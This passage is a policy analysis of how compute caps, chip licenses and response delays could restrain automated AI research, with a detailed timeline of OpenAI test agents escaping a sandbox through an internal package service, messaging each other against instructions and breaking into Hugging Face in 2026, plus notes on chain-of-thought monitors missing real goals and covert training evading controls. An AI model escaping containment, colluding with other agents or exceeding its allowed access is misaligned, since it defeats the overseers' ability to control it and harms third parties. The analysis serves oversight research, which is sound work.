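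If a company loses half its chips while algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it takes 7.6 months to get back to where it started. Without the cut, it could have trained with the same improved algorithms and twice as much compute. The cut may also slow the efficiency gains. If halving the chips halves the pace of research, the yearly gain falls from threefold to 1.7-fold, and the company needs 15 months to recover.

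If software efficiency tripled each year, a regulator would have to cut an allowance of 10,000 chips to about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two to hold capabilities steady. At ten times that pace, the allowance would have to halve every 23 days, and less than one chip would be left after a year. No government could run a licensing system with cuts that fast, especially if the same chips served hospitals. A cap that works for a year or two at today's pace could become useless within weeks if research accelerated as much as Chan and colleagues think possible.

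Software progress also weakens limits on chips beyond the companies under the cap. Scher and Thiergart point out that the amount of hardware under monitoring has to grow as training becomes cheaper, since smaller clusters can reach the same capability. Barnett's 2026 paper describes the extreme case, in which one consumer GPU is enough to train a dangerous model and governing compute becomes infeasible. He argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well. He suggests tracking and interviewing researchers, but notes that this would be far less effective once AI systems do the research.

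### Which limits survive new methods

All computation takes operations and energy, whatever the algorithm. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI body, argued from this that compute caps would apply to any type of AI, though it conceded that more efficient algorithms could make a fixed threshold unworkable. Unlike compute caps, other restraints depend on how developers currently train models.

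| Restraint | What it relies on | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Halting chips without a license | Computation needs a working chip | Unlicensed chips |
| A cap on total operations | Computation takes operations | More capability per operation |
| A cap on energy | Operations take energy | More capability per operation, or less energy for each one |
| Slow links between racks | Training chips exchange a lot of data | Methods that exchange updates rarely |
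| A threshold on the compute behind one model | Capable models need large training runs | Smaller runs, distillation, or more computation at inference |
| Detecting the rhythm of training | Chips compute and exchange data in step | Irregular or forward-only training |

Efficiency gains weaken the caps on operations and energy, but a regulator can lower them without redesigning the mechanism. Energy is the less exact measure because the operator can change how much energy each operation uses. On installed chips, the operator can change this only within a limited range, and better software can't reduce it to zero.

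The restraints in the last three rows can fail more abruptly. Connection limits are the clearest case, since existing training methods could already get around a moderate one. Training thresholds have a similar problem because, as Ansari notes, letting a model reason for longer, or produce many answers and keep the best, can greatly change how dangerous it is without adding training compute. Clymer doubts that his verification limits would hold once AI systems invent new algorithms, and that doubt applies most strongly to these three restraints.

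Limits also change what researchers look for. Barnett's 2025 study suggests that strict caps could push them toward innovations that need less compute, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some algorithmic advances improve models even at low levels of compute. A company under a bandwidth limit could assign thousands of AI researchers to develop training methods that use less bandwidth. This work suits automation because they could test each idea on a small cluster and measure the result precisely. Under a cap on total operations, by contrast, each test would use up part of the company's allowance.

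## How fast restraints could act

A restraint on automated research has to reach the chips before the progress it was meant to delay has happened. Response latency is the time from an event that calls for restraint until computation slows or stops. The chips add very little to this time, most of which is spent waiting for people to notice the event, tell someone with authority and agree on what to do, and for existing licenses to expire, which can take weeks.

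### Five delays between an event and a halt

Response latency is the sum of five delays:

L = t_detect + t_report + t_decide + t_deliver + t_effect

Detection ends when a person or a monitor notices the event. Reporting ends when the news reaches someone who can act on it, and decision ends when that person orders a restraint. Delivery is the time the order takes to reach the chips, and effect is the time the chips take to slow down or stop.

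| Delay | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 to 30 seconds, for a classifier reading a chip's signals | 8 days, for OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face |
| Reporting | Seconds, for an automatic alert (assumed) | 3 days under a bill before Congress; about 40 days for one warning inside OpenAI |
| Decision | 30 minutes, under a new OpenAI rule | 19 months so far, for the Chip Security Act |
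| Delivery | Seconds, for a signed command that the owner does not block (assumed) | 90 days, for a 90-day license renewed just before the decision |
| Effect | Under 0.1 milliseconds, for throttling inside the chip | 9 days, for OpenAI to find and stop remaining copies of a model |

The fast cases add up to about half an hour, and one human decision takes nearly all of that time. They come from separate experiments, designs and company rules, and nobody appears to have combined them. The slow cases come from unrelated events, so adding them up would mean little, but several are long enough to matter individually.

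The fast figure for detection applies to covert training. No classifier exists for detecting automated research, and the closest substitutes are statistics that companies compile from their own records. Anthropic published its automation figures for August in September. If research were moving ten times as fast as it is today, then by the time such a figure was three weeks old, the company would have made about seven months of progress at today's pace.

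### How long a license keeps a chip running

Chan and colleagues modeled that tenfold pace, a year's progress in about five weeks, for fully automated research. At that pace, each day of delay would allow as much progress as 10.4 days do now.

If a licensing authority decides on a random day to stop renewing a chip's license, the chip keeps running for half the license's length on average and the full length at most. For a 90-day license, that is 45 days on average and 90 days at most. The table converts these waits into progress at today's pace. Its last column is based on a 1 in 10,000 chance that each renewal fails because of a network fault or a clerical error.

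| License length | Average and longest wait | Progress during the wait, at today's pace | Chance that a chip misses a renewal in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 and 90 days | 15 months and 2.6 years | 0.04% |
| 30 days | 15 and 30 days | 5 and 10 months | 0.1% |
| 7 days | 3.5 and 7 days | 5 and 10 weeks | 0.5% |
| 1 day | 12 and 24 hours | 5 and 10 days | 4% |
| 1 hour | 30 and 60 minutes | 5 and 10 hours | 58% |

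A 90-day license would therefore be nearly useless against research moving at that pace, even if the authority decided instantly. Petrie's firmware design allows stored licenses, which lengthen the wait further. Three spare 7-day licenses would raise the longest wait from 7 days to 28.

How quickly a company's chips stop also depends on how their renewal dates are spread. If all 10,000 chips renew on the same day and the authority decides the next morning to stop them, every chip runs for another 89 days. If the renewal dates are spread evenly, the chips stop gradually, with half of them off after 45 days. The average wait across all possible decision dates is the same in both arrangements, but staggered dates remove the risk that a decision comes just after every chip has renewed.

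Shorter licenses make chips depend more on the authority that issues them. If 10 million chips each needed a new license every hour, the authority would have to sign about 2,800 a second without interruption. An attacker who took the authority offline for two hours would halt all of those chips, including the ones serving hospitals. If the authority unfairly refused a renewal, the owner would have an hour to get a court order before the chips stopped.

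Operators can protect themselves from outages by renewing licenses early, but like storing licenses, this also delays the effect of a refusal. If they always renew with two days left, an outage of up to two days halts nothing, but a refusal also has no effect for at least two days.

### What OpenAI's agents did before anyone stopped them

The best evidence on human delay is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped through Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. They also used it to exchange messages, although they were supposed to work separately. OpenAI's August technical report allows a fairly exact timeline.

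| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the compromised service offline |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
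| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and blocks the test |
| July 23 | Staff report that all work with this family of models has shut down |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference with the main model involved and its derivatives |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down another copy from the same family |

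OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after the attack began. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. On July 17, OpenAI had even contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

The alert on July 19 concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. Investigators linked it to Hugging Face only after they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognized them.

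Better sensors would have solved only part of the problem, because reporting and decision-making also failed. People inside OpenAI saw signs of trouble in late May, but about 40 days later the leaders handling the July 5 incident still did not see the significance of the message board. The June 27 alert did reach responders, two weeks before the attack, but they let the test continue after correctly tracing the alert to it.

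OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This monitoring reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces as it works, and OpenAI had not applied it to these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using the investigation's findings, so the monitor may have done worse on an unfamiliar attack.

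Stopping the models took several more days because staff had to find each job and each copy. Expiring licenses would have made that search unnecessary, but they would also have halted everyone else's work on the same chips.

### The pauses that followed

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training for its latest models intended for release, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. It had identified its agents as the attackers 29 days earlier, on July 20. The pause began before the announcement, but OpenAI did not give a start date. If the two weeks were over by August 18, the pause began no later than August 4, 15 days after OpenAI identified the attackers.

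OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold beyond the two weeks because it wanted evidence from smaller runs first, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

A second pause seems to have come faster. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access on September 20, and that the company had announced a pause for its most capable models by September 25. The Associated Press linked that pause to incidents earlier in the summer, so the five-day gap may not be OpenAI's response time to a single event.

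Very short licenses add little when human delays are this long. If an authority had taken nine days to identify a problem, as OpenAI did in July, a weekly license would have stopped the chips after 12.5 days on average, and an hourly license after about nine. Licenses of between a day and a week look like a reasonable compromise until the people involved get much faster.

### What a company's own pause leaves out

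OpenAI was acting on its own chips, so it could read the logs, give orders to staff and stop a job without asking a court. It also did not have to convince a rival that the job had stopped. A regulator would have none of these advantages, so it might take longer to act on the same evidence.

A regulator might also hear about an incident late, or never. The Institute for Progress (IFP) writes in a 2026 report that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose what happened. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the government. At the tenfold pace, research would advance in those 72 hours about as far as it does in a month today.

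The July attack was also unusually noticeable. Its victim investigated and published its findings within days. If a company's research became five times faster, no outside party would find an intruder in its own systems, and the employees best placed to notice the change might welcome it.

There is little outside evidence on the delays. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings in May and June and the response after July 13 fall outside those dates, so the account of them comes mostly from OpenAI.

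These cases could also make restraint look slower than it needs to be. OpenAI had not planned for this kind of incident, and its strongest monitoring was switched off for the tests. A regulator that already had monitors running and an agreed plan could avoid much of that delay.

### Deciding before the event

Chan and colleagues argue that progress during such an acceleration would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. The simplest way to save time is to set a default beforehand that applies if nobody reaches a decision.

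OpenAI now has a rule of this kind. Fortune reports that its monitoring tools should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run. On June 27 the default was to continue, and the run went on because nobody saw a need to stop it. The network scan was real, so the new rule would probably have stopped it if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe enough.

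People still carry out the pause under this rule, but OpenAI says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Both versions depend on the monitor, so a fast trigger does not help with activity the monitor misses. Fortune notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real goals.

Automatic triggers work best with quantities that a machine can count. A metered chip, for example, can halt when it uses up its allowance, without a human decision. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a similar approach to reporting within a government-led project, where staff would have to report at regular intervals, whenever compute passed set thresholds, and whenever they detected a worrying capability. The first two conditions give staff little discretion over whether to report, but the third still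 depends on someone's judgment. A trigger based on the share of research that AI systems do would be harder still to automate, because the company would be assessing its own research.

Expiring licenses can also stop chips when authorities can't agree on what to do, but only if each renewal requires a decision. Suppose three governments must agree every week to renew. If they are deadlocked after an incident, the chips stop within seven days. If a computer instead renews every license unless an official objects, the chips keep running through a deadlock, and even an objection stops them only when the current license expires. Authorities would be tempted to automate renewals for convenience, especially with short licenses.

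### The verification program proposed by IFP

IFP wants the US government to prepare for pacing without committing to it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would write guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated research and "if-then" commitments tied to those thresholds. The guidelines would also include plans for moving researchers and chips to safety work, to defenses against misuse, and to products that use existing AI.

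IFP says crossing a threshold would prompt officials to consider such a shift, and they would still have to decide whether to make it. Having the plan ready could save weeks of argument about what to do, but the guidelines don't limit how long officials may take. IFP's caution is understandable, given how uncertain the thresholds are, but it leaves one of the longest delays in place.

IFP's larger proposal is an AI Verification Consortium of government, industry and philanthropic funders. It would develop the tools described in earlier sections, including data-center meters, more secure chips and spot checks by recomputation. IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. The price of equipment is another obstacle, since one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal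 test cluster tens of millions.

The consortium would set up shared hardware for experiments, coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data center, and run an adversarial contest. Each team would get a small cluster, perhaps less than one megawatt, and sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without getting caught and to teams that proved someone else had cheated. If the organizers recorded how long each discovery took, the contest could provide the first realistic figures for how long it takes to catch determined cheaters.

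IFP warns that without such tools, governments seeking an international agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns. Inspectors could not quickly distinguish dangerous work from other work, so a pause would have to cover both.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project released in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), goes much further. It recommends, rather than predicts, "Plan A", in which the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

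In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial summary by a contributor to the scenario, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips. They would trace existing chips through sales records and power use, and move them to licensed data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. The project estimates that the countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Both countries would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate.

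*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and then the whole world pauses new training runs, probably by verifying that data centers run only inference. Longer negotiations follow. Pausing all training first means that countries don't have to detect and debate each dangerous project during the talks, but it also stops harmless training. Inference-only verification would let research agents keep working unless the agreement restricted them separately.

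Preparation is the slowest step. According to the contributor's summary, the monitoring technology is one to two years away. In the model by Chan and colleagues, progress reaches ten times today's pace about a year and a half after AI systems take over all the research. A government that waited for full automation to start work might therefore have its monitors ready around the time that each month brought as much progress as ten months do today. Starting earlier costs comparatively little, which is the strongest argument for IFP's program, even if nobody ever needs to use it.

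The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A gives plenty of detail on making computing visible to governments but has no actual procedures for how the two governments would make decisions. This is a serious gap because even if monitors detected a violation in seconds, the governments could spend months disagreeing about whether it was one before responding.

Fast restraints on declared chips also do nothing about hidden ones. A country that hid 1.5 percent of its 10 million H100-class chips would have 150,000 outside the system, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in about two days at the rate used in earlier examples. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of that relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It would presumably need less time if its researchers found better algorithms than expected.

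### Weighing false alarms against delay

A faster response leaves less time to check whether an alarm is real. Suppose a rule halts flagged chips immediately and keeps them halted until someone has reviewed the alarm. Halting first does less harm on average than reviewing first if

p × H > (1 − p) × W

Here p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, H is the harm from another day of the forbidden work, and W is the value of a day's permitted work on the same chips. In the earlier example of 10,000 monitored chips, the classifier correctly flagged 99 and wrongly flagged 303, so halting first is better if H is more than about three times W. If only 10 chips were breaking the rule, H would have to be more than about 31 times W, because nearly all the alarms would be false.

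The length of the review cancels out of the formula because both losses grow with it, but it still determines the total loss. If reviewers cleared the 303 wrongly flagged chips in an hour, the owner would lose 303 chip-hours, about 0.1 percent of the cluster's daily capacity. If the review took nine days, the owner would lose about 65,000 chip-hours. Quick reviews therefore make automatic halts far easier to accept, and a regulator that wants such halts should probably hire reviewers before introducing them.

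Faster research strengthens the case for halting first. If the harm from a day's violation grows with the pace of progress, H rises about tenfold at the pace Chan and colleagues describe. A regulator who thought H and W were equal at today's pace would then have good reason to halt first if one alarm in four is genuine, but not if only one in 32 is.

The formula leaves out deliberate false alarms. A hacker who got into a few of a rival's machines could trigger the automatic shutdown of the cluster by running something that resembles covert training. Slowing the chips at the first alarm and halting them only if nobody clears it within an hour would limit the damage, but an owner who was training covertly could then continue for that hour at reduced speed.

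Automatic action is hardest to justify when nobody can undo it. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes kill switches in Plan A that would let the rival country destroy chips added after the deal if the deal broke down. At $30,000 a chip, mistakenly destroying 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, and the country that lost them might treat it as an attack. A weekly license would take up to seven days to halt the same chips, but the two governments could switch them back on.
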